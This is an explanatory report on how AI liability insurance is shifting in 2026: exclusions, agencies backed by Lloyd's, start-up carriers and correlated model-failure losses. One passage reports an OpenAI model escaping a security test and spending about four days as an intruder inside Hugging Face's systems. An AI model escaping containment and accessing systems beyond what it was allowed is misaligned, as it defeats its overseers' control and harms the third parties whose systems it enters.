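# Will AI liability move to offshore and thinly capitalized insurers? Evidence from earlier cases of regulatory arbitrage

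## How liability can end up with an insurer that cannot pay

A business buys liability insurance by paying a premium to an insurance company, called the carrier. If a court later orders the business to compensate someone it harmed, the carrier pays, up to the policy's limit. The carrier must still have money when the claim arrives, which can be years after it collected the premium. Regulators therefore require carriers to hold capital (called surplus in US insurance law), meaning assets beyond their liabilities, to absorb losses worse than they expected. A thinly capitalized carrier holds so little capital that one severe but plausible loss would make it insolvent.

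Companies that take on risk must hold capital, which costs money, and the amount required varies by type of company and by country. Risk therefore tends to move to where it costs less to hold. Economists and lawyers have observed this movement, which this report calls risk migration, in banking, credit protection and several lines of insurance. AI liability may migrate too, because insurers have begun to exclude AI from their standard liability policies, and businesses that use it must find cover elsewhere or go without. Few AI claims have been resolved, so most of the evidence on whether the liability will end up with insurers too weak to pay it has to come from older cases.

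### One claim, from the injured person to the reinsurer

*Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports on a suit against Google by parents in North Carolina whose 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with the company's AI. Google could no doubt pay any damages the court awarded.

Suppose instead that the defendant is a small software company that sold a school a tutoring chatbot it had built on a large developer's model. The software company is the deployer, the business that offers the AI to users. A court awards an injured student's family $3 million against the company, which has $200,000 in the bank.

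The deployer first seeks payment from the developer, but their contract probably caps what the developer owes. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), such caps shift the remaining risk from AI vendors to deployers, and from deployers to consumers. The cap does not bind the family, who can sue the developer directly, but they must then prove that the developer is itself liable.

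Next the deployer looks to its ordinary business liability policy. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) explains that since January 2026 carriers have been able to attach a standard clause that excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI. If this carrier attached it, the deployer is left with a separate AI liability policy with a $3 million limit. It bought that policy from a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies but bears none of the risk. The policy has a licensed carrier's name on it, but that carrier has passed 90% of the risk to a reinsurer, an insurer of insurers, in another country. So $2.7 million of the family's money depends on a company that they have never heard of and that the deployer may not have heard of either.

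If the reinsurer fails, the carrier still owes the whole $3 million. That protects the family well if theirs is the only claim, but much less if the carrier faces several hundred such claims at once and has only enough capital for the 10% it meant to keep. The family would then be one of many creditors. A guaranty fund, a state scheme that pays some claims against failed insurers by charging the surviving ones, may help a little. Harrington's *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*, a survey with data up to 1989, found that, outside workers' compensation, most states capped these payments at $300,000 or less per claim, which would be at most a tenth of the award. Some kinds of policy usually have no guaranty fund coverage.

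The companies in this chain, and others that could take their place, work under different rules:

| Company | What it does | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted carrier | Sells policies under a licence from the state | The state oversees its policy forms, rates and capital; a guaranty fund normally stands behind it |
| Surplus lines carrier | Covers risks that admitted carriers decline | It has more freedom over forms and prices; usually no guaranty fund |
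| Managing general agent (MGA) | Designs, prices and sells policies for a carrier | It needs a licence as an agent but no insurer's capital, since the carrier bears the risk |
| Fronting carrier | Issues policies and passes most of the risk to a reinsurer | It follows the rules for its own type of carrier and owes every claim in full |
| Reinsurer | Insures other insurers | Its home supervisor sets its capital; US states mainly control how much relief its customers may claim |
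| Captive | Insures the business that owns it | The state or country that licenses it usually sets lighter capital and reporting rules |

Two American rules come up repeatedly in this report. Risk-based capital is a formula that ties a carrier's minimum capital to the riskiness of its business and investments, and supervisors must step in as its capital falls toward that minimum. Credit for reinsurance lets a carrier hold less against a risk it has reinsured. Regulators often grant the credit only if the reinsurer meets certain standards or posts collateral, meaning assets or bank guarantees that back its promise to pay. The credit makes sense when the reinsurer can pay, but otherwise the carrier still bears the risk and has less capital to cover it.

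### Regulatory arbitrage, specialization and diversification

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a transaction so that the same economic risk falls under lighter rules. In a 1997 article, the law professor Frank Partnoy defined it by its purpose, as transactions designed to "reduce costs or capture profit opportunities created by differential regulations or laws". The tax scholar Victor Fleischer defined it by its structure, as shaping a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy 2019) gives both definitions. Fleischer's is more useful for insurance, because an outsider can compare a deal's substance with its regulatory treatment without knowing the parties' intent.

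The term "regulatory arbitrage" needs a limited definition. Murray (2026) complains in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* that there is little agreement on what it covers. Murray traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and objects that some writers now apply it to all legal avoidance throughout history, which makes every regulation look futile.

Ordinary arbitrage closes the price gap it exploits. If the same good sells for $1 in one place and $2 in another, traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices meet. Partnoy argues that the gap in regulatory arbitrage persists because it comes from a rule. Suppose a bank holds a share worth $100, and the capital its regulator requires against the share costs another 1%, so the position costs $101. A derivative with the same gains and losses has a capital cost of only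 0.5%, so the same position costs $100.50. Trading will not close that gap, which lasts until the political process changes the rule. If the same reasoning holds for insurance, competition between a strictly regulated insurer and a lightly regulated one will not erode the lightly regulated insurer's advantage, and if anything will move customers to it.

Risk often moves between insurers for reasons other than looser rules. One is specialization. A managing general agent with engineers on its staff may be able to tell a well-tested AI product from a bad one when a general insurer cannot, and any business it wins that way it would also win under equal capital rules. Another is diversification. A large reinsurer may hold AI liability alongside earthquake and car accident risks. Because these rarely go wrong in the same year, the same capital can back several of them, and the reinsurer needs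 less capital for the same degree of safety. A fair test is whether the deal would still go through if both sides faced the same capital and disclosure rules, and whether it leaves as much money available to pay the claimant as before.

The test is hard for outsiders to apply because the paperwork for honest and deceptive reinsurance can look identical. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, found a way to separate the two statistically. An insurer that reinsures to spread its risk can safely sell more policies, so its total premiums may grow, but there is no particular reason for the premiums it keeps after paying reinsurers to grow faster than its rivals'. If an insurer uses reinsurance to hide rapid growth from underpriced policies, the premiums it keeps should also grow rapidly, and it should later have to report larger claims than it did at first.

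Harrington and Danzon tested this on American general liability insurers in 1980–82, when prices were falling before the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. They could not observe prices for identical policies, so they measured how much each insurer had raised its estimate of a given year's claims five years later. Insurers that had passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers generally grew faster and later raised their estimates by more. The results gave little support to the alternative explanation that newcomers won business because they underestimated future claims, since inexperience did not predict both fast growth and large revisions. The evidence is indirect, and they also found that claims had risen unexpectedly across the whole industry, so some of the shortfall in the original estimates was bad luck.

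### Why a firm may prefer weak cover

A company that insures its own warehouse against fire has a reason to check the insurer, because the company bears the loss if the insurer fails. With liability insurance, the money is for the injured person, who had no say in choosing the insurer and usually learns its name after the accident. How carefully the policyholder chooses depends on what it would lose if the insurer failed, and some firms would lose little.

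A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages that a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. For this person, being liable for $100,000 is no worse than being liable for $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Full insurance would cover all $100,000, so seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses that they would never have borne, and they may well decide not to buy it.

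Let p be the chance of an accident, L the harm and y the firm's assets, with y smaller than L. Going uninsured costs the firm p × y on average, while a fairly priced full policy costs p × L, which is more. A firm that cares only about average cost therefore never buys insurance voluntarily. A firm that dislikes risk might, and Shavell shows that it buys no cover if its assets are below a critical level and full cover if they are above it. The level depends on how strongly the firm dislikes risk. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common textbook assumption, and the chance of an accident is 1%, the critical level for a $100,000 harm is about $50,250, or roughly half the harm.

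Where courts hold firms liable only for carelessness, the motive to insure is even weaker, because a firm can escape liability by being careful. Shavell allows that firms may still want insurance if they are unsure what a court will count as careful. In AI cases, what courts will count as careful is very uncertain.

In Shavell's model insurers always pay, so firms choose between cover that pays and no cover. But many firms have to show that they are insured. Legislators require liability insurance for some activities, and CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have it. Harrington argued that when insurance is compulsory, people with few assets to protect will want low-premium, low-quality cover, and the market can be expected to sell it to them.

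Shavell's numbers show why a firm with few assets would choose a weak carrier. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and a customer requires the firm to have a $100,000 policy. A strong carrier charges the fair price of $1,000. A weak carrier, which will turn out to be insolvent half the time, can charge $500. A firm with $30,000 that buys the weak policy also keeps a 0.5% chance of losing everything, which costs it $150 on average. Its total expected cost is therefore $650, compared with $1,000 for the strong policy. Without the customer's requirement, it would buy no insurance and lose $300 on average. An injured person collects $100,000 if the firm used the strong carrier, but has an even chance of collecting only $30,000 if it used the weak one. For a firm with more than $100,000, the two policies cost the same on average and the strong one removes the risk, so the firm has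 good reason to choose it. Weak carriers therefore tend to attract the firms least able to pay claims themselves if the carrier fails.

Guaranty funds do not solve this problem and may make it worse. Harrington argued that they let buyers stop worrying about an insurer's financial strength, so weak insurers with low premiums can enter and grow. The usual remedy is to leave buyers with part of the loss so that they choose more carefully. Harrington noted that this does nothing when a judgment-proof firm's liability insurer fails, because someone else bears the loss.

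Harrington and Danzon stress that an insurer's willingness to risk failure depends on what it would lose. An old company with a good name and thousands of customers who renew each year would lose a lot, so it has reason to hold plenty of capital. A company with little to lose has an incentive to hold less capital, charge less and accept a higher risk of failure. Liability insurance suits that strategy because insurers collect premiums at once, while claims in lines such as product liability take five years or more on average to pay. Sound insurers may then cut their own prices below cost for a while to keep their customers, so underpricing by a few companies can lower prices across a whole market.

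Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements are both common answers to judgment-proof firms. Shavell (2005) compares them in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Both can make firms think harder about the risks they take, but both can also shut out poorer firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance encourages care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium to match, but it weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. CSIS reports that insurers currently cannot see which AI models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist.

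Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful. Trout, who works at an AI insurance firm, argues that insurers could improve safety among the companies that build the most advanced models, though probably not without a legal mandate. Trout's proposed mandate would concentrate on catastrophic risks, encourage a specialized or customer-owned insurer and bar pure captives. Shavell's argument easily justifies the last condition, because a captive that a developer funds by itself, and that buys no reinsurance, pays claims with the developer's own money. How well any mandate works therefore depends on which insurers it accepts.

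### When the losses arrive together

Even if liability moves to thinly capitalized insurers, the harm could be small, because such an insurer can pay claims for decades if they arrive one at a time. It fails when losses are correlated, meaning that one cause leads to claims on many policies at once.

A hypothetical carrier has $50 million of capital and has sold 1,000 AI liability policies of $1 million each. Each policy has a 1% chance per year of a full loss. The expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million, and the carrier collects $10 million in premiums to cover it, ignoring expenses. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the annual total, which measures how much it typically varies from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3.1 million. A year with $20 million of losses would then be very rare and would use up a fifth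 of the capital, so the carrier appears to hold more capital than it needs.

Now suppose that many of the policyholders have built their products on the same model. Half the expected loss still comes from unrelated accidents, but the other half comes from a possible fault in the shared model. The fault has a 1-in-60 chance of appearing in any year and would cause a full loss on 30% of the policies, or $300 million. That averages $5 million a year, so the total expected loss is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is now about $38 million. In the year of the fault, the carrier owes about $305 million and has $60 million, including that year's premiums, so claimants get about 20% of what they are owed.

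In years without the fault, the carrier looks better than its independent twin, with average losses of $5 million against premiums of $10 million. It has about an 85% chance of going ten years without the fault. A regulator or broker who judged the carrier by a decade of results would most likely conclude that it was charging too much.

The carrier would need about $295 million of capital to survive the fault. If investors require 8% a year on that capital beyond what the carrier earns by investing it, the capital costs nearly $24,000 per policy. Adding $10,000 of expected losses brings the premium to about $34,000. The carrier with $50 million spends only $4,000 per policy on capital. Because it would leave $245 million of claims unpaid if the fault occurred, its own expected payments are only about $6,000 per policy, and it can break even at a premium of $10,000. It can therefore charge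 less than a third as much for the same policy with the same limit.

That comparison is a little unfair to strong insurers. A large, diversified company need not set aside $295 million for AI alone, because the same capital can also back policies for unrelated risks such as hurricanes. An insurer that sells only AI cover cannot share its capital across different risks in this way.

The probabilities here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the mechanism is less speculative. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole defective run and produce thousands of identical claims. CSIS argues that because so many businesses rely on so few AI models, a single model failure could cause thousands of losses among unrelated policyholders, and that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly.

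### Four questions for the earlier cases

Liability ends up with an insurer that cannot pay when several things go wrong together. A market full of careless buyers can come to no harm because its losses are independent, and a market with highly correlated losses can have careful buyers who insist on strong insurers. We therefore ask about each problem separately, using the same four questions for every historical case.

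1. Did strong carriers withdraw? If well-capitalized insurers go on selling cover at a price that buyers will pay, weak ones have little room to grow. A strong insurer may of course leave simply because it cannot price the risk, with no thought of arbitrage on anyone's part.
2. Did buyers care about the carrier's strength? Firms with assets to protect usually should. Firms that bought insurance to satisfy a law or a customer may not have looked beyond the premium.
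3. Did regulators treat a weak promise as a strong one? They can do so by licensing the carrier, by granting credit for reinsurance without adequate collateral, or by letting a flimsy policy meet an insurance requirement.
4. Were the losses correlated? If they were, a long run of good results says very little about whether the carrier could have paid.

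## Who insures AI liability in 2026, and with whose capital

Large American liability carriers have so far mostly prepared to stop covering AI rather than actually stopped. State regulators have let them exclude AI from many kinds of policy, but nobody has published how often they do so. Most AI liability therefore probably remains with ordinary carriers, which are financially strong but never charged for the risk. Most specialists that sell explicit AI cover are agencies using other companies' capital, and the best known rely on Lloyd's of London.

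### The exclusions of 2026

Many American carriers build their policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI, which carriers could use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three clauses for general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims for injury and damage. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, arising out of generative AI. A narrower clause excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another applies to products the business has sold or work it has finished.

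The scope of the new generative AI exclusions depends on what counts as generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", the trade association of independent insurance agents, gives ISO's definition as a machine-learning model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That plainly covers chatbots and image generators. A carrier's lawyer could argue that it also covers systems that only sort or predict, since their outputs could be called responses.

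The exclusion can also apply when the connection to AI is slight. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, on a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a broader exclusion of its own for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. The exclusion, as quoted by CSIS, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley would have grounds to refuse a claim even if the claimant only alleged that AI played a part.

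*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a note to policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, points out that a business may hold separate policies for data breaches, professional mistakes and employment disputes. If each insurer adds exclusions like these, an AI claim can fall outside all of them. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, although insurers did not design them for claims over an AI system's output.

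According to CSIS, ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money or changing files. Six days later Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models, which had escaped a security test. A post-mortem with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent, even without an AI exclusion.

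### Filing an exclusion and applying it

A carrier that files an exclusion may use it but does not have to. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) calls such a filing a "back-pocket tool" and says underwriters attach the clause case by case. Some states let a carrier use a form once a set period has passed without an objection, so it makes sense to file early. AIG has secured the option to exclude generative AI but, CSIS reports, has no current plans to use it. Lockton's *Spotlight*, a broker's guide to AI cover, describes AI exclusions as the exception. Even Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO clauses, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

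The published counts all measure filings:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% approved | Requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI, as of April 2026 | The Information, cited by CSIS |
| Over 41% approved, under 1% rejected | Generative AI exclusions among forms filed from January 1 to April 21, 2026 | The data firm Insuraviews, cited by Big "I" |
| 4,078 records, of which 2,369 were in force | State-level filing records up to July 31, 2026 | Trades Coverage, cited by Rosanes |

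The two approval rates conflict less than they seem to, and on either figure regulators rarely block filings. In the second sample, regulators had approved 41% of filings and rejected 1%. They had presumably not yet decided on the rest, so they had approved about 98% of those they had decided on. The few rejections mostly concerned overly broad wording or a missing definition of generative AI.

The third count is easy to mistake for a number of policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) draws on the same 2,369 records, but its headline describes them as commercial general liability (CGL) policies. A carrier that files one clause in 40 states would presumably account for 40 records, even if none of its policies included the clause.

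The filings show which insurers want the option to exclude generative AI claims. Insuraviews found that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, with Liberty Mutual and AXA together accounting for almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. A business with $1 million of ordinary cover and $10 million of umbrella cover could therefore lose $10 million of its $11 million in cover for an AI claim, even if its ordinary policy had no AI exclusion.

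Competition may slow insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a carrier's policies harder to sell, and that some carriers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. John Doyle, who runs the large broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle's objection is expected because brokers work for buyers, but buyers have some power when insurers compete for business. Even so, CSIS thinks AI exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals.

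### Silent exposure in ordinary policies

An ordinary policy may cover an AI claim without mentioning AI, unless the carrier has added an exclusion. Insurers call this silent exposure. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* gives the example of malpractice insurance. If a doctor injures a patient by relying on a wrong suggestion from an AI system, the patient's claim is still for malpractice.

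Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an estimate from the report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Most of it is in cyber, directors and officers, general liability, and technology errors and omissions policies (which cover mistakes by technology companies). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the report with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers and universities. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if companies conclude that their ordinary policies are unreliable. Rosanes notes that, for this reason, some people in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated.

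A high figure is plausible whoever calculated it, because nearly every business that uses AI agents has ordinary insurance and very few have bought AI policies. The exact number depends heavily on how exposure is measured. Suppose a company has $20 million of ordinary liability cover and a $1 million AI policy. About 95% of its cover is silent when measured by policy limits, but the silent share of its expected claims could be far lower if most of them would fall under the AI policy.

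Sources with less commercial interest agree that insurers do not know how much AI risk they carry. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market. The organisers warned that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* describes AI exposure building up in liability policies while prices fall. An insurer that cuts prices while a risk it has not measured grows may set aside too little for claims.

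For an injured person, though, the advantage of silent cover from a large carrier is that the carrier can almost certainly pay. It may dispute whether the policy covers an AI claim, but it has the money if it loses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a ranking by the investment bank Evercore ISI that put Chubb, AIG, Zurich, AXA XL and Allianz among the insurers most exposed to AI. These are some of the largest insurers in the world, with premiums and capital from many unrelated lines. Each time such a carrier excludes AI from a policy, less AI liability is backed by a strong balance sheet.

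### Agencies and the capital of Lloyd's

Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA) that sells cover for AI systems that underperform, invent facts or break regulations. CSIS reports that Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and is backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital through their Lloyd's syndicates. Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for medium and large businesses that use generative AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, and its policyholders include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs.

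Ross (2026) describes Testudo as a start-up backed by Lloyd's that took part in a ten-week Lloyd's accelerator programme. Such a programme can help a start-up find insurers willing to back it. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that AIUC's certificate also comes with Lloyd's underwriting. Lloyd's is a market of many separate insurers, and only those that sign a policy owe its claims, so a policyholder cannot tell from the Lloyd's name alone who will pay.

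The insurers at Lloyd's are called syndicates. Members, today mostly companies, supply a syndicate's capital in return for its profits. Several syndicates often share one policy, and each owes only the percentage it signed for, even if another cannot pay.

A claim against a syndicate can draw on several sources of money, in a fixed order:

1. The syndicate pays from its premiums and other assets, which trustees hold for the benefit of policyholders.
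2. If those run out, each member pays its share from capital it has deposited at Lloyd's. Lloyd's sets the deposit according to the risks the member has taken, and one member's deposit does not pay another member's debts.
3. If a member still cannot pay, Lloyd's can use its Central Fund, to which all members contribute. It can also call on members for more money, up to a limit.

Policyholders have no right to payment from the Central Fund, because Lloyd's governing council decides whether to use it. But Lloyd's has a strong reason to pay, since every syndicate relies on Lloyd's reputation. Rating agencies give the whole market a single financial strength rating because the Central Fund supports all its syndicates. A.M. Best, which specializes in insurers, raised its rating of Lloyd's from A to A+ in 2024.

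Suppose a court orders an AI deployer to pay $25 million, and the deployer has an agency policy for that amount. The agency owes nothing, though it may handle the claim. If one syndicate signed for 60% of the policy and another for 40% (invented shares), they owe $15 million and $10 million. If the second syndicate and its members can find only $6 million, the first still owes only $15 million. If Lloyd's covers the missing $4 million from its Central Fund, the claimant receives everything. Otherwise the claimant receives $21 million and must pursue the deployer for the rest. An American guaranty fund would not normally help, because Lloyd's syndicates usually sell in the United States as surplus lines insurers.

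If the syndicates' own reinsurers fail to pay, the members' deposits and the Central Fund are still available to cover the claim. A thinly capitalized fronting carrier cannot offer that protection. An agency policy backed by Lloyd's is therefore a poor example of liability moving to an insurer that cannot pay, even if the agency is a year old and has very little money.

The agency's judgment is a bigger concern than the syndicates' capital. An agency typically earns commission on the policies it sells while its backers bear the losses, and this arrangement has gone badly for insurers in other lines of business. Testudo's chief executive told Ross that the company can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its use of AI and its model provider. Knowing the provider should help an agency avoid selling too many policies to businesses that depend on the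 same model, but an hour leaves little time to check whether a customer's safeguards work.

### Munich Re and insurers that add AI to existing policies

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold AI cover under the name aiSure since 2018. According to CSIS, the insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy level or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re has, for example, insured an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. aiSure is partly a performance guarantee, so it pays for losses that no liability policy would cover, but Lockton lists forms of aiSure that also cover legal damages.

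HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, sells AI liability cover for everyday accidents. aicentral's *The coverage gap* lists some of HSB's own scenarios, such as an AI-managed heating and ventilation system that creates a slip hazard and a chatbot's installation guide that leads to water damage. HSB's place in a very large group is reassuring, but a parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts, so a careful buyer would still check HSB's own capital and rating.

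According to aicentral, HSB's policy fills exactly the gaps that the ISO exclusions create. But Rosanes reports a claim by Trades Coverage that no admitted product replaces the excluded cover. Either HSB sells its policy outside the admitted market or that claim is too strong.

Other insurers add AI wording to policies they already sell. CSIS reports that CFC, a London specialist, did so across seven product lines in June 2026. CFC extended its intellectual property policy in September (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Beazley, a large Lloyd's insurer, asks structured questions about how a customer governs its AI before offering cover. Leung and colleagues found that Coalition, a cyber insurer, concentrates on deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks. Cowbell, another cyber specialist, introduced a separate policy in November for small and medium-sized firms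 that use AI agents (Rosanes 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

CFC, Coalition and Cowbell all sell at least some of their policies as agents for other carriers, so customers have to check the policy to see which carrier insures them. An insurer that adds wording to cover AI to a $5 million policy usually leaves the limit at $5 million, so AI claims share that limit with all other claims. The insurer may also cap AI losses at a small part of the limit.

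The firms that most need cover may not be able to get it this way. AXA XL's AI extension, which CSIS describes as the first significant one from a leading carrier, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can more easily inspect a model that its customer controls. A company that deploys a tutoring chatbot built on a large developer's model would probably struggle to buy this kind of cover.

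### New carriers and venture capital

Corgi, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, is itself an insurance carrier. SiliconANGLE's *Corgi raises $160M at $1.3B valuation to expand AI-native insurance platform* (2026) reports that it obtained its licence in July 2025 and has raised more than $268 million in total. Customers add its AI liability cover to a technology errors and omissions policy. The cover applies to biased algorithms, harmful output, attacks on models and failures of autonomous systems. Corgi says it can quote a price in under ten minutes.

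Policyholders depend on the surplus of the licensed insurance company, which none of the headline figures measures. The $1.3 billion valuation is what investors think the shares are worth, not money available to pay claims. The $268 million in funding is a closer measure, but a start-up spends much of its funding on staff, software and marketing. Suppose a start-up raises $268 million and puts $50 million of it into its carrier. If claims exceed the carrier's assets by $30 million, the parent may choose to add more, but it normally has no duty to and may already have spent the money.

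American carriers report their surplus to regulators every year, so a buyer can look it up. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Bolivar (2026), in *Corgi lands carrier approval to scale AI-powered startup insurance*, gives Corgi's surplus or a financial strength rating. Bolivar reports that Corgi's annual recurring revenue passed $40 million within about six months of its licence. Harrington and Danzon found that fast growth tended to accompany underpricing among liability insurers in the early 1980s. That is a reason to check Corgi's reserves and surplus, though every successful new insurer grows quickly at first.

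Corgi's customers also give some reason for concern. They are start-ups, many of which have few assets and may buy insurance because an investor or a large customer insists on it. They can add cover when they sign a bigger contract, according to SiliconANGLE. Lovable, which sells an AI coding tool, obtained its AIUC certificate to satisfy large companies' purchasing departments, according to Stan. Those departments could demand a well-capitalized carrier, but if they ask only for proof of insurance, judgment-proof start-ups will tend to choose an insurer by price.

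Harbor, another San Francisco start-up, is smaller still. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it raised $10 million and plans to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with "its own money". If that phrase is literal and no larger insurer backs Harbor, the $10 million would cover less than half of one $25 million claim.

Relm, an insurer based in Bermuda, is the clearest sign so far of AI liability moving offshore. Lockton lists an AI policy from Relm that pays when a customer's other insurance has reached its limit or does not cover a claim. The policy's coverage includes bodily injury and property damage, so a business could use it to replace coverage removed by the ISO exclusions. However, Relm is only one company, which is not enough to show a trend, and insurers based in Bermuda are not necessarily financially weak.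 Much more AI liability could be moving offshore through reinsurance contracts, which insurers rarely publish.

### The dispute over whether AI is insurable

Insurers often judge whether a risk is insurable using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The criteria include whether losses are random, how large the worst loss could be, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as the customer does.

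CSIS reports that in October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of the criteria, had serious difficulty with five and satisfied one. CSIS gives two versions of the three failures. Both include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but the third is the frequency of losses in one version and their average size in the other.

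The Geneva Association also published a grid, originally developed by Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those gaps would presumably exist without AI, because each line of insurance covers only certain kinds of harm. A crime policy, for example, would not pay for discrimination in hiring even if a human manager were responsible.

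Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance started tiny and grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also recommend dividing AI liability into separate categories, since problems in one need not affect the others. Their essay appeared in spring 2026, before the CSIS paper. A draft (Sharkey and Abraham 2025) is dated November 4, 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect.

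Their point about categories answers one of CSIS's arguments well. CSIS says AI losses have no stable average because they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a misleading airline chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But no insurer would price those two risks together. An insurer that looked only at chatbots giving customers wrong information would probably find a much narrower range.

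Dividing the risk into categories helps less with correlated losses. If one faulty model gives thousands of businesses the same bad medical advice, all the claims are for bodily injury and arrive together. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the clearest new problem for insurers, and that most of the other threats were familiar risks involving a new tool. AIUC is more optimistic about the long run. It argues in its report that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry cooperates.

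Abraham and Sharkey may well be right that the market will supply AI cover, but much of it could come from thinly capitalized insurers that undercut strong ones. The market would then meet demand for AI insurance without ensuring that claimants get paid.

### What the missing figures conceal

Nobody publishes the total premium for AI liability cover or the total amount insurers have promised to pay. American carriers report their premiums to regulators by line of business, and AI claims can fall under several lines at once. The most systematic survey of the market, by Leung and colleagues, had to rely mainly on product pages, press releases, filings and trade news. They counted a risk as covered if an insurer's public description named it, and they treat the result as an upper limit because the policy itself may cover less.

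It is therefore impossible to say what share of AI liability is held by Lloyd's, large carriers, start-ups or offshore insurers. Knowing the limit per customer helps very little, because the total also depends on how many policies an agency has sold. At $25 million per policy, its backers could owe up to $250 million on ten policies or $5 billion on 200. How much of that could fall due at once depends on how many of the customers built their products on the same model.

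## How AI developers carry their own liability

The companies that build the most advanced AI models carry most of their liability themselves. They buy some insurance, but it covers only a small part of what courts could order them to pay, and their contracts leave customers with much of the liability for injuries. The largest AI claims may therefore never reach an outside insurer, whether well or thinly capitalized. Victims' compensation would then depend on how much money the developer has left when the claim arrives and who else it owes.

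### OpenAI's cover and Anthropic's settlement

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person said the cover was much smaller, according to Dey, who summarized the report for Reuters. The newspaper's sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might have to pay. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

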